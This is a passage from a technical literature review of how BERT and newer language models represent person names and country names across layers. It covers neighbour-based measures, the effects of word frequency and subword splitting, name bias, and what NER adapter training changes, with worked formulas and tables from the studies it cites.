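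Voita and colleagues' account suggests how the neighbours of names should change in BERT, although they didn't examine names. At the middle layers, an occurrence of "France" might have occurrences of "Germany" and "Spain" among its nearest neighbours. Near the top, more of its neighbours should be other occurrences of "France". Neighbour purity would remain high, because those neighbours are also countries, but it would no longer show much about how different countries group together. A study of individual occurrences should therefore exclude neighbours that are the same word.

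Ambiguous names should behave differently. BERT has to predict the same vocabulary entry for "Jordan" the country and "Jordan" the basketball player, so their vectors might move closer together again in the last layers. That would reduce purity even if BERT had distinguished the two correctly in earlier layers.

When a name is split into several pieces, the model has to predict each piece. The final-layer vector for "son" in "Johanson" should therefore be more specific to "son", which could bring the name closer to others with the same ending. Names may also change more than common words near the top layers, since Voita and colleagues found that the reconstruction stage altered rare tokens more than frequent ones.

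Averaging a word's vectors across its occurrences should weaken some of these effects. If "France" has only one vector, its neighbours can't include other occurrences of "France", and "Germany" may still be the closest word even if the two have moved apart.

The evidence from BERT itself is mixed. The score for names in Liu and colleagues' probes fell at layer 12, as one might expect if the last layer partly replaced information about type with information about the exact word. In Laicher and colleagues' study, clusters matched word form slightly better with vectors from layer 12 (0.389) than with the average of layers 9 to 12 (0.334), which also fits. However, shared letters explained very few of the last-layer clusters found by Dalvi and colleagues, so surnames probably don't regroup much by their pieces. The general fall in self-similarity also seems to count against reconstruction, but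 the two are compatible, because a word's occurrences can become less alike on average and still be closer to each other than to any other word.

### Proper nouns in newer models

More recent evidence comes from Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, who studied two encoders, ModernBERT and BigBird (in a large version based on RoBERTa), and two decoders, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. They used 539 English documents of 1,000 to 1,500 words and automatically tagged each word's part of speech. To measure how neighbourhoods changed, they used information imbalance. For two layers A and B of a document with N tokens,

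imbalance from A to B = average over tokens of (rank at B of the token's nearest neighbour at A) / (N / 2)

Suppose a document has 1,200 tokens and the nearest neighbour of "Kenya" at layer 10 is "Uganda". If "Uganda" is the third-closest token to "Kenya" at layer 1, this pair contributes 3/600, or 0.005, to the imbalance from layer 10 to layer 1. If it is the 450th-closest, it contributes 0.75. An average near 0 means that close neighbours at layer A are also close at layer B, while an average near 1 means that the neighbourhoods are unrelated. The imbalance can differ between the two directions, because layer A may predict the neighbours at layer B better than B predicts those at A.

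Vallisa and colleagues calculated the imbalance from every layer to the first and last layers, and averaged it separately for each of eight parts of speech. A noun's nearest neighbour could still be any kind of word, so the measure could detect a noun moving towards a verb.

Proper nouns had consistently low imbalance, so they kept their neighbours more than other words generally did. The researchers attribute this to a name referring to largely the same thing whatever the surrounding words. Determiners, pronouns and prepositions also stayed close to their original neighbours in the encoders, but in the middle layers of the decoders they changed more than other words did. This might be because a decoder can't use the noun after "the" when it processes "the".

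In the encoders, neighbourhoods changed so much in the first few layers that the imbalance relative to layer 1 levelled off almost immediately, while in the decoders, words lost their original neighbours gradually. ModernBERT's neighbourhoods also reorganised late, at around layer 19, for every part of speech.

The study compared each word only with others in the same document, so the stability of proper nouns doesn't show that countries cluster with countries. In a report about Kenya that mentions no other country, the nearest neighbour of "Kenya" could be "Nairobi", "Kenyan" or another "Kenya". Repetition may explain some of the stability, since two occurrences of a name can stay close at every layer. It can't explain all of it, because "the" is repeated even more often and its neighbours changed considerably in the decoders. The study also grouped people, places and companies together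 as proper nouns.

The researchers then tested whether these changes alone could reveal a word's part of speech. Along with imbalance, they used intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many independent directions the vectors around a token vary in. One can estimate it by shrinking a sphere around the token and counting the neighbours that remain:

dimension = log(share of neighbours remaining) / log(new radius / old radius)

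If halving the radius leaves a quarter of the neighbours, the dimension is 2. Using both measures from all four models, a simple classifier distinguished content words, such as nouns and verbs, from determiners, pronouns and prepositions with 87.8% accuracy and an F1 of 0.830. When the researchers shuffled the measurements within each token, accuracy fell to 59.3% and F1 to 0.389. Choosing among seven parts of speech was harder. Accuracy was 52.9%, and it fell to 17.1% after shuffling.

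These main tests left out proper nouns, which behaved too differently from other words. Counting proper nouns as content words lowered the individual models' F1 by 2 to 8 points. We can therefore learn about a word's grammar from how its nearest neighbours change, but there was no comparable test for distinguishing people from places.

### Neighbours and word associations

Schiekiera and colleagues tested whether words with nearby vectors in a model are also related in its responses to prompts. They used eight decoders and 5,000 common English nouns, and compared each model's vectors with its own word associations, not those of human participants. In one task, the model was given a noun and up to 16 others, and chose the two most closely related to the first. This was repeated until the choices had covered every other noun in the vocabulary. In the other task, the model was given a noun and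 freely produced five associated words. Two nouns counted as similar if the model gave similar responses to them.

The table shows how many of a noun's nearest neighbours in the vectors were also its nearest neighbours by some other measure, averaged over models, layers and types of prompt:

| Compared with | Overlap for 5 neighbours | Overlap for 200 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| The model's choices from lists | 0.20 | 0.29 |
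| fastText | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| BERT's last layer | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Vectors of the other seven models | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Chance | 0.001 | 0.04 |

Free associations matched the vectors less well than choices from lists did, with a best overlap of 0.18. All these values are far above chance, but most of a noun's closest neighbours in the vectors weren't its closest neighbours by the model's choices. BERT's low figure may be partly due to outlier dimensions, since the researchers seem to have used raw cosines for its last layer but centred the other models' vectors.

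The best layer depended strongly on how each noun's vector was obtained. When the noun appeared in a single prompt, such as a question about its meaning, the vectors matched the choices from lists best at about 30% of the model's depth. Averaging the noun's vectors over 50 ordinary sentences moved the best match to about 72%. Bommasani and colleagues had found a similar shift to higher layers in BERT as they averaged over more sentences. A claim that words group by meaning "in the middle layers" may therefore hold for one kind of vector but not another.

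### Do neighbourhoods settle towards the top?

Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, compared neighbourhoods between adjacent layers in 31 models, using inputs from 30 tasks. Most of the models were embedders, which produce a single vector for a whole text. For each text, they found its 20 nearest neighbours at two adjacent layers and calculated

retention = (neighbours found at both layers) / (neighbours found at either layer)

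This is stricter than neighbour overlap. If 10 of the 20 neighbours stay the same, overlap is 10/20, or 0.5, but retention is 10/30, or 0.33. To see whether neighbourhoods became more stable with depth, the researchers subtracted average retention in the first third of the layers from that in the last third:

| Type of model | Number of models | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder embedders | 13 | +0.015 |
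| Decoder embedders | 12 | +0.144 |
| Other decoders | 6 | +0.121 |

Neighbourhoods in the decoders became more stable towards the top layers, while those in the encoders showed almost no trend on average. But individual encoders differed widely, even those built on BERT-base. The change was +0.101 for BGE-base, −0.006 for GTE-base and −0.124 for E5-base, so further training can evidently alter the pattern. These measurements are for whole texts, and the neighbours of individual names might change quite differently.

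A layer with high retention can still be important. Jiang and colleagues removed the layers that changed neighbourhoods least, using five models and three tasks. On average, this reduced performance more than removing layers at random, whether they removed 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the eligible layers.

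## How much of the category comes from the word and how much from the sentence?

For most names, the word alone is a strong clue to its category, and a few neighbouring words supply much of the remaining information. The sentence matters more for names such as "Jordan", "Chad", "Georgia" and "Paris", which can refer to a place or a person. Rare names are also difficult, because BERT had few examples to learn from and its tokeniser often splits them into pieces.

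### What the word alone provides

Names already group together in static vectors, which are the same in every sentence. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Open Named Entity Modeling from Embedding Distribution*, trained word2vec vectors on Wikipedia and examined them using lists of people, places and organisations. The five nearest neighbours of Fohnsdorf, an Austrian town, were Kirchham, Colbitz, Parkentin, Hohenthurn and Coburg, all places in Austria or Germany. The researchers then modelled each type of name as a ball around the average of known examples, so that a word counts as a name of that type if

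distance from the word's vector to the centre ≤ radius

In their plots, however, the clouds for people, places and organisations had almost the same centre. A ball of this kind may therefore be better at separating names from other words than people from places. (The plots came from t-SNE, so the overlap could be partly an artefact.)

BERT's table of token vectors is also static. Zhao and colleagues compared it with other ways of representing a word by a single vector, using their 34 classes:

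| One vector per word | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.267 |
| fastText | 0.626 |
| BERT's token vectors, averaged over pieces | 0.652 |
| GloVe | 0.680 |
| word2vec-style vectors trained on the test's own Wikipedia corpus | 0.787 |
| BERT's contextual vectors, averaged over sentences (layers 10 and 11) | 0.808 |

BERT's token vectors were no better than GloVe's, so its advantage must come from the layers above. The averaged contextual vectors came close to the score of almost 0.85 for individual occurrences, but this small gap doesn't show that context is unimportant, because the tasks differ. With one vector per word, the classifier predicts whether "airheads" can ever be a food and, separately, whether it can ever be a film. With individual occurrences, it has to predict which one the word means in a particular sentence.

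### How many surrounding words BERT needs

Zhao and colleagues also gave BERT only the target word and up to 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 words on each side. With no surrounding words, every layer performed about equally badly. Giving BERT the word alone is essentially the context-0 method, so context-0 vectors may not show categories becoming clearer with depth even when contextual vectors do.

The nearest two to four words helped the most, and wider windows added little. One sentence in the data was "The Azande speak Zande, which they call Pa-Zande." Without context, the classifiers failed to identify "Zande" as a language, since it can also be the name of a people. Two words on each side were enough, because they included "speak".

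BERT still gained slightly from wider windows, especially in its upper layers, but a simple average of the token vectors got worse with windows of 16 and 32 words, presumably because distant words diluted the useful ones. Extra text may also lack useful clues. In a sentence saying only that an actor "had been in Goodfellas", nothing nearby clearly indicates a film, and BERT's token vectors for the title didn't reveal that it was one either.

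This dataset probably makes the word alone look less useful than it is in ordinary text. Its test words belong to about 1.8 classes on average. "Roberta" appears as a person, a town and a musical, and each of these meanings counts as much as France the country.

The researchers also trained BERT to label parts of speech while allowing each word to attend only to its closest neighbours. Accuracy was 88.6% with no neighbours, 97.3% with two on each side and 97.7% with the whole sentence. Information can move two words further at each layer, so it can travel up to 24 words over twelve layers, and the 97.3% result doesn't show that two words of context are enough. The main experiment avoids this problem because BERT never received the words outside the window.

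### Hiding the name or the sentence

Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, tested how well BERT-large could recognise names with only part of the usual input. For the word-only test, they trained a version on single words. For the sentence-only test, they took a normally trained version and replaced one word at a time with an unused vocabulary entry. They tested the models on CoNLL-2003, Wikipedia text and an older news dataset called MUC-6, with these F1 scores for individual words:

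| Input | CoNLL-2003 | Wikipedia | MUC-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and sentence | 92.5 | 75.2 | 96.7 |
| Word only | 80.3 | 58.0 | 76.5 |
| Sentence only | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.5 |
| Lookup table of training names, without BERT | 67.7 | 39.8 | 65.2 |

The word was more informative than the sentence on all three datasets, but by very different margins. Its lead was 29 points on CoNLL-2003, partly because of repeated names. About 65% of the words in the test set's names also appear in names in the training set, compared with only 42% for the Wikipedia text, where the lead was 6 points. MUC-6 has almost as much repetition as CoNLL-2003, but its sentences contain more clues to the category. A title such as "Mr." precedes 35% of its person names, compared with less than 3% in CoNLL-2003.

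The sentence-only scores are rough estimates. The replacement symbol was unfamiliar to the model, which probably lowered them. But hiding one word at a time leaves the rest of a longer name visible, which may have raised them. With "Nicholas" hidden, for example, "Romanov" still suggests a person.

Some sentences don't reveal the type of a hidden word. Agarwal and colleagues gave people 200 examples that an older sentence-only system had labelled wrongly, and the majority answer was right for only 23.5% of them. One sentence described Alessandra Mussolini as the granddaughter of [hidden word]'s "Fascist dictator". Most people guessed that the hidden word was a person, but it was "Italy". BERT was right on about half of the examples that people got wrong, perhaps because it had learned patterns in news text that readers don't notice.

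BERT may also combine information from the word and the sentence imperfectly. Choosing the correct answer whenever either the word-only or the sentence-only version had it would give a Wikipedia score of 86.8, compared with 75.2 for the complete model. No real system could choose so well, because this requires knowing the answer. The same procedure only equalled the complete model on CoNLL-2003 and did worse on MUC-6.

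### Names that can be either

Ordinary test sets contain too few misleading names to show how well a model uses the sentence. *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduces a test set of 5,275 Wikipedia sentences in which the name suggests the wrong type. In one sentence, "Obama" is a city in Japan, and in another, "Madrid" is the politician Patricia Madrid. A standard tagger had confidently mislabelled each sentence, but a simple tagger could label it correctly from the words around the name alone. A control set contains the same names in easier sentences.

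These are the F1 scores after training on CoNLL-2003, using a variant of BERT called SpanBERT:

| System | Misleading names | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tagger using BERT's frozen vectors | 38.3 | 98.1 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 75.5 | 98.7 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 75.6 | 98.5 |

The systems nearly always found where the name began and ended, so the errors were in its type. Neither a larger model nor a training set four times the size helped. Despite the score of 38.3, the frozen vectors may still contain the information needed to interpret "Madrid" correctly, because a tagger trained on news, where Madrid is almost always a place, has little reason to learn to use it. The researchers selected sentences that another tagger had got wrong, so the scores don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary text.

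Studies that average a word's vectors over many sentences have a different problem with such names. If a share p of the sentences about "Jordan" concern the country,

average vector = p × (average as a country) + (1 − p) × (average as a person)

Suppose that countries have the vector (1, 0) and people have (0, 1). If 80% of the sentences containing "Jordan" are about the country and the rest are clearly about a person, the word's average vector is (0.8, 0.2). Its cosine is 0.97 with other countries and 0.24 with people, so its nearest neighbours will all be countries even though a fifth of the occurrences refer to people. If the two senses are equally common, the average is (0.5, 0.5), which doesn't resemble any of the occurrences. The same average could also come from sentences that don't make clear whether "Jordan" is a country or a person, so the individual vectors are needed to distinguish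 these cases.

The average also depends on the text. "Chad" is probably a person more often in restaurant reviews than in world news, so its average could move from one category to the other even if the model stayed the same. A probe may still detect a minority sense, since the 0.2 remains in the vector. This could be partly why Zhao and colleagues' averages scored so well on a test in which words could belong to several classes.

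### Splitting rare names

Rare names appear less often in BERT's training text, are more likely to be split by its tokeniser, and may refer to different kinds of people or places, and the effects of these differences are easy to confuse. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, examined 3,757 American first names. In BERT, a name's frequency had a rank correlation of 0.835 with whether the tokeniser kept it whole. It kept 62% of names associated with white men whole, but only 8% of those associated with Black women. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, found a similar pattern for countries. The frequency of a country's name had a correlation of 0.82 with the country's GDP and explained 38% of the variation in the number of pieces the name was split into.

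Splitting a word into pieces can make it harder to interpret because the pieces also occur in many unrelated words. Zhao and colleagues give the example of "glutamate", which becomes "g", "lu", "tama" and "te". The sentence containing it mentions brain development, which is a clue to the word's class, but it also contains "neurotransmitters", split into six pieces. They suggest that noise from all these short pieces may have obscured the clue.

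Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content of Contextualized Word Representations*, tested the effect of splitting among words of similar frequency. They compared cosine similarities from BERT-base with similarities from WordNet. For nouns with a single sense, the rank correlation was 0.52 when both words were whole and 0.44 when both were split. For nouns with several senses, splitting did not lower the correlation (0.39 whole, 0.41 split). In most word groups, pairs with split words did worse in the lower layers but improved faster with depth, as attention brought in more of the context. The study excluded proper nouns, but the same pattern may well hold for names. If so, a category with many split names would become clear in later layers than one with mostly whole names.

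Averaging the pieces can also make two split names look more alike than they are. Suppose that each name has k pieces, and that any two pieces have a cosine of c, whether or not they come from the same name. If all the pieces have the same length, the cosine between the two averages is

c / (1/k + (1 − 1/k) × c)

With c = 0.5, this gives 0.5 for whole names, 0.67 for names of two pieces and 0.75 for names of three. The individual pieces are no more similar than before, but averaging has cancelled some of the differences between them. Garí Soler and colleagues found higher cosines between two split words than between two whole ones. However, pairs with one split word had the lowest cosines, and under this simple model they would fall in between, so averaging can't be the whole explanation.

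The results for countries also depend on how researchers combine the pieces of a name. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the pieces, names with several pieces were more similar to one another than whole names were (mean cosine 0.668 versus 0.628). When they used only the first piece, names with several pieces were less similar to one another than whole names were (0.589 versus 0.625).

### The effect of frequency

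To study frequency without the effect of splitting names into several tokens, Zhou and colleagues compared only the 134 countries whose names are single tokens in cased BERT-base. The least frequent tenth had a mean cosine similarity of 0.610 with one another, compared with 0.582 for the most frequent tenth. France had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with 21 other countries, and Haiti with 59. The difference persisted when the researchers put every name into identical sentences, so it doesn't come only from differences between the sentences the countries appeared in.

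But the effect is small. Frequency explained 8% of the variation in a country's average similarity to the others, and 9% when the sentences were identical. The study also used raw cosine similarities from the last four layers, where a single dimension can dominate the result.

The effect on predictions was larger. When the researchers hid country names in Wikipedia sentences, BERT recovered 42% of the frequent ones and 26% of the infrequent ones. They then trained it further on 1,000 sentences about each of 20 countries. Performance rose by 13% for those countries and fell by 3% for the others. Because the tokens stayed the same, this is fairly direct evidence that exposure matters. Part of the gain may just come from BERT guessing those countries more often, since their share of all guesses more than doubled from 17%.

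Wolfe and Caliskan found that BERT's vectors for rare first names vary less between sentences. They took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "Taylor" and substituted each of the other names, so that "I saw Taylor last week" became "I saw Latisha last week". They then measured each name's self-similarity, which is how similar its vectors are across sentences. At layer 9, the rank correlation between a name's frequency and its self-similarity was −0.69. Names that the tokenizer splits into pieces had an average self-similarity of 0.84, compared with 0.77 for whole names. Splitting could raise self-similarity even if frequency had no effect, because each piece always has the name's other pieces in its context.

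They interpreted the result as overfitting, meaning that BERT had adapted rare names too closely to the few contexts in its training text. Their argument relied on a second finding, that the vectors of rare names changed more between the lookup table and later layers. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported a bug in that calculation and, after correcting it, no longer found a significant correlation between a name's frequency and the similarity of its vectors across layers. The result about variation between sentences still stands, but the overfitting explanation now has little support.

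Frequent words also tend to have more senses, which should spread out their vectors too. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) measured the radius of the smallest sphere that could contain ten of a word's contextual vectors. In a set of ordinary words, frequency alone explained 48% of the variation in radius, the number of senses alone explained 45%, and the two together explained 58%. Frequency therefore adds 13 percentage points beyond the number of senses, but 35 points could be due to either. A common name such as "Jordan" may have widely spread vectors both because it is frequent and because it has several senses.

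### Meaning and famous bearers

A name can also acquire associations from particular people. *You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020) studied this mainly in models that generate text. Given only "Donald", the largest GPT-2 model gave "Trump" a 70.8% probability of being the next word. The probability rose to 99.0% after an introduction mentioning a CNN report and was still 34.1% after one about a best friend.

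The associations a model forms with a first name depend on its training text. The largest GPT-2 model, trained on web pages, produced the expected surname for 51% of people prominent in the news when given only their first names. An earlier GPT model trained on fiction did so for none of them. BERT wasn't tested, but it was trained on books and Wikipedia, so it might have stronger associations with historical figures than with politicians in the news.

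The paper did test RoBERTa after training it to answer questions. Swapping two people's names in a passage changed the base model's answer 15.7% of the time on average, and 36.8% of the time for "Meghan". A name shared with someone famous can still look just as much like a person's name, but a name with other meanings might not. Text that the models generated about someone called Virginia or Irma was unusually easy to recognise, probably because Virginia is also a state and Irma was also a hurricane.

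An and Rudinger found differences by race among names split into the same number of pieces, so splitting can't explain those differences. Frequency could have contributed, since the researchers didn't hold it constant. They tried to remove the differences by expanding the training questions with names spread evenly across groups and numbers of pieces. This had little effect, which suggests that the differences come mostly from BERT's original training.

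Splitting a name into several tokens may matter less for newer models' choices. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* found that the number of tokens in a name didn't seem to affect which of two names a model chose. The experiment measured only choices, so splitting could still affect the models' vectors.

Unequal splitting can skew a comparison of people with countries. About 69% of country names are single tokens in cased BERT, while the share for first names ranges from 8% to 62% across demographic groups. If a word list contains many split names and few split countries, the two groups could separate partly because of the tokeniser. Using only single-token names and countries of similar frequency would largely avoid this, but would leave out most of the rare ones.

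## What happened to person names and countries when BERT was trained for NER?

The most direct evidence comes from Sevastjanova and colleagues, who compared BERT-base with and without NER training on CoNLL-2003. The NER-trained model mostly separated person names from countries in an upper layer when the input was single words, but training made almost no visible difference when the input was whole sentences. The sentence result matters more in practice because NER systems work on sentences, but it rests on two-dimensional plots, which could miss a real change.

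### What an adapter can change

The NER model was BERT with an adapter, so its original weights were the same as before. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, introduced adapters for BERT so that a single copy of the model could serve many tasks. They put two small modules in every layer, one after the attention step and one after the feed-forward step. Each module compresses a word's vector h to m numbers, applies a nonlinear function f, expands the result to 768 numbers and adds it to h:

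new h = h + W₂ · f(W₁ h + b₁) + b₂

The weights start close to zero, so at first the module passes h on almost unchanged. Training then adjusts the modules, a few rescaling settings in each layer, and the final classifier. With m = 64, each module has 2 × 768 × 64 + 768 + 64 = 99,136 trainable parameters, so the 24 modules in BERT-base have about 2.4 million in total.

This design limits what training can do. The table of token vectors is fixed, so the two models should be practically identical at layer 0. An adapter also handles each word separately, so it can't itself carry information from "treaty" to "Jordan". However, it changes the vectors that the next attention step compares and mixes, so later layers may combine the words differently. Apart from a constant shift, each module can move words along at most m of the 768 directions. That is still plenty, because a single direction could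 separate people from countries.

Adapters seem to lose very little accuracy in NER. In *Crowdsourcing Learning as Domain Adaptation* (2021), BERT scored 89.26 with adapters and about 5 million trainable parameters, compared with 89.32 when all 108 million were trained. But two models with the same score can have quite different vectors. In *On the Effectiveness of Adapter-based Tuning for Pretrained Language Model Adaptation* (2021), He, Liu and colleagues calculated the cosine similarities among 5,000 tokens before and after training and correlated the two sets. At every layer of BERT-base, adapters preserved the original similarities better than full fine-tuning did. Those tests used tasks that involved classifying or comparing sentences. If the same is true of NER, a study that uses adapters will understate how much full fine-tuning changes the vectors for names and countries.

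### Two models and four word lists

Sevastjanova and colleagues loaded their adapters from a public repository introduced in *AdapterHub* (2020). They didn't name the NER adapter's creator. One that fits their description is the adapter Sterz documents in *Adapter bert-base-uncased-ner-pfeiffer for bert-base-uncased*. It has only one module per layer, after the feed-forward step. According to *Adapter-based Approaches to Knowledge-enhanced Language Models* (2024), this simpler design performs about as well as the original.

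Both models were uncased BERT-base. The four word lists contained male names, female names, high-GDP countries and low-GDP countries, with roughly 100 words in each. The researchers averaged each word's contextual vectors over up to 300 Yelp sentences. For any name missing from BERT's vocabulary, they averaged the vectors of its pieces.

The models were compared by neighbour overlap, the share of each word's ten nearest neighbours on a PCA plot that were the same in both. With about 200 names and 200 countries, random placement would give a neighbour purity of about 0.5 and a neighbour overlap of 10/399, or 2.5%. The published results are plots and individual examples, with no averages to compare with these figures.

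### Four clusters at layer 11

In the early layers, words had similar neighbours in both models, and neither model separated names from countries well. Adapters in these layers may generally do little, which would explain the similarity. On a sentence-comparison task, Houlsby and colleagues removed the trained adapters from the five lowest layers with almost no loss of accuracy. The poor separation is compatible with the probing results, since a probe can identify many names from layers where people and countries are not in separate groups.

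At layer 11, the context-0 vectors of the NER model formed four clusters. The two larger ones contained person names and countries. One of the smaller ones contained rare person names, such as Nevaeh, and the other contained long country names, such as Trinidad and Tobago. Words in the two smaller clusters had nearly the same neighbours as in the original BERT, so Sevastjanova and colleagues concluded that the adapter had probably learned nothing new about them. The clusters did not separate names by gender.

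The contextual vectors gave very different results. At the same layer, the plots for the two models were almost identical, and both divided the person names by gender. A review that mentions Maria will often contain "she" or "her", and attention can pass this information to the vector for "Maria". The researchers concluded that most of their models obtained gender from the sentence rather than the name. That may be too strong, because a PCA plot can hide a distinction that a probe would find. In describing the contextual plots, the researchers don't say whether countries were separate from people.

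### Maverick, Jordan, Chad and Eswatini

The researchers also picked out several words. One of them, "Maverick", had more countries than person names among its neighbours in the original BERT, but more person names in the NER model. This is the change one would hope for from NER training, but a single example is weak evidence. If a word's ten neighbours were random, countries would be in the majority 38% of the time, and so would people. About 14% of names, or 28 out of 200, would then switch from mostly countries to mostly people by chance. The number of names that switched in each direction would be much more informative.

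"Jordan" and "Chad" were closer to person names than to countries in the NER model. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since both are also first names. The researchers reported it only for the NER model, so NER training may not have caused it.

Eswatini had an average cosine similarity of 0.31 to the countries on each list, while most countries had about 0.8. The researchers concluded that the model did not recognise it as a country. This is likely because Swaziland only changed its name to Eswatini in 2018, the year of BERT's release. The name would have been rare in BERT's training text and absent from the 1996 news stories used for NER. It is also unlikely to appear in the Yelp dataset that the researchers cite, which dates from 2015, so the figure of 0.31 probably comes from a context-0 vector. If so, the model processed an unfamiliar name without a surrounding sentence, and it might do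 much better with a phrase such as "the government of Eswatini".

These similarities come from the full vectors, so projection can't have distorted them. But they are raw cosines, and 0.8 would be easier to interpret if we knew the average similarity between a country and a person name in the same layer.

The NER model did not separate rich countries from poor ones. Most countries were about equally similar to both lists, which makes sense because the CoNLL-2003 labels give a model no reason to distinguish them. However, the vectors could still contain information about wealth. Suppose that every country's vector has length 1 and a component of 0.1 along some "wealth" direction, positive for rich countries and negative for poor ones. If the countries are otherwise equally similar, a rich country's average similarity to the rich list exceeds its similarity to the poor list by

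0.1 × 0.1 − 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.02

Such a small difference would be easy to miss in a scatter plot, but a probe could use it to classify every country correctly.

### Why single words and sentences gave different results

The same adapter reorganised the context-0 vectors and left the contextual plot almost unchanged. One reason may be that a lone word has no context to indicate its type, so to label "Maria" by itself, an NER model has to learn what type of name it usually is. The training data probably includes some cases like this, because news stories contain bylines and datelines that consist of little more than a name. The original BERT learned to predict words, a task that depends less on sorting isolated names by type.

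One of the study's sentiment adapters provides some support for this explanation. It was the only model to separate names by gender even without context, and its training examples included phrases of one or two words. The researchers suggested that isolated words were therefore less unnatural as input for this model than for the others.

Liu and colleagues' probes showed that the original BERT, given a full sentence, already represents a lot about a name's type. The adapter may therefore have needed to make only modest changes for the final classifier to use this information.

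The contextual vectors may also have changed in ways that the plots did not show. PCA plots only the two directions with the most variance. In this invented example, NER training doubles the distance between people and countries for both kinds of vector, which multiplies the variance in that direction by four:

| Source of variation | Contextual, before | Contextual, after | Context-0, before | Context-0, after |
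|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 9 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Topic of the text | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Person or country | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

In the context-0 vectors, the difference between people and countries moves from third place to first after training, and two clear groups appear. The plot of the contextual vectors looks nearly the same before and after training because it shows gender and topic both times, so the similarity doesn't prove that training had no effect on names in sentences. Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few outlier dimensions dominate cosine similarity. If a few also account for most of the variance here, they could hide such an effect too.

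I think the contextual result is the better guide to real NER, because a tagger almost always has a sentence to work with. The context-0 result is still relevant, since Agarwal and colleagues found that BERT-large could recognise most CoNLL-2003 names from the word alone, so it clearly relies heavily on associations between words and types. The contextual vectors are also an imperfect match for NER, because they are averages over restaurant and other business reviews, while a tagger trained on CoNLL-2003 labels individual occurrences in news. A change that helped the model decide whether a particular "Jordan" was a person might largely disappear in the average.

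### Are the four clusters real?

Sevastjanova and colleagues checked whether the projection had created the four clusters. They displayed all 768 values of each vector as a column of coloured pixels and found that the columns within each cluster had similar patterns. This is fairly good evidence that the clusters also exist in the full vectors, although it is hard to judge by eye how far apart they are. The check doesn't validate the neighbour overlaps, which the researchers calculated from the plots.

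PCA plots show which of BERT's vectors are close together more accurately for some words than for others. *LayerFlow* (Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues, 2025) compared plots of BERT's vectors with the nearest neighbours in the full space. For "strike", in two middle layers, PCA often put an occurrence in a different cluster from its true nearest neighbour. For "cell", PCA separated mobile phones, biological cells and prison cells, and the plot appeared reliable on several measures of quality. The 2022 plots of names and countries, particularly the contextual ones, would need the same check.

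Even if the clusters are real, some may not reflect categories. Sevastjanova and colleagues suspected that the two small clusters came from averaging subword pieces, because rare and long names are often missing from BERT's vocabulary. Garí Soler and colleagues found that context-0 vectors are especially poor for such words. They compared BERT's similarities between single-sense nouns with WordNet's, using the nouns both in ten sentences and alone. For pairs of whole words, the rank correlation was 0.52 in sentences and between 0.37 and 0.43 alone, depending on word frequency. For pairs of split words, it was between 0.42 and 0.47 in sentences and less than 0.3 alone.

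But splitting is probably not the whole explanation. Garí Soler and colleagues also tested CharacterBERT, a variant that builds each word's vector from its letters and never splits words. The words that BERT would split were unusually similar to one another in this model too, so their rarity or some other property may make them similar. Rare person names and long country names formed two clusters rather than one, so something besides being split must distinguish them. This could be their category or the difference between a single word in fragments and a name of several words.

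The way that NER models learn from split names could explain why Nevaeh kept its old neighbours. In Devlin and colleagues' method, the classifier uses only the first piece of each word, so the other pieces have no labels of their own. Suppose that the adapter's training did the same, and that it moved the first piece by a distance d without moving the others. For a name with k pieces,

movement of the average = d / k

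A name split into three pieces would then move only a third as far as a name that isn't split. But the other pieces would also move somewhat, because the adapter processes every token. This explanation works less well for Trinidad and Tobago, since each of its three words would have a label. For that name, averaging in the vector for "and" may matter more.

An and Rudinger used a test that could help to separate these explanations. They took two groups of names, averaged three randomly chosen vectors from each, assigned every name to the closer average, and counted the correct assignments. They then regrouped the names at random 10,000 times to see how often a random grouping scored higher than the real one. Their vectors represented a fine-tuned BERT's errors on questions, but the test would work as well on word vectors. If it separated whole from split person names more accurately than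 split person names from split countries, the number of pieces in a word would probably matter more than its category.

Using an uncased model adds another complication. If Turkey was on the country list and the search for sentences ignored capitals, its contextual vector would mostly represent the food. A cased model could avoid some of this confusion and might respond differently to NER training.

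The study also covered only one NER adapter, so another training run might produce different clusters. Two NLP researchers, both co-authors of the paper, explored the plots. They could search many combinations of layers, lists and plots for interesting patterns, and nobody tested how often similar patterns would arise by chance. This was a reasonable way to demonstrate new software, which was the paper's main purpose, but it is a weak basis for general claims about NER training. The researchers suggested combining the plots with probes, because agreement between the two would make an artefact less likely.

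### A measurement that would settle it

A better test would calculate neighbour purity and neighbour overlap from all 768 dimensions, at every layer from 0 to 12. It would compare the original BERT with several fully fine-tuned versions and several with adapters, all trained on CoNLL-2003 from different random seeds. The vectors would need standardising first. The main quantity at each layer would be

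gain in purity = purity after NER training − purity before NER training

Overlap would reveal changes that leave purity the same, such as France moving closer to Germany and further from Kenya. If overlap was 90% or more for contextual vectors, then little changed, as the nearly identical plots suggested. The overlap between two models fine-tuned with different seeds would show how much of the change was specific to a single run.

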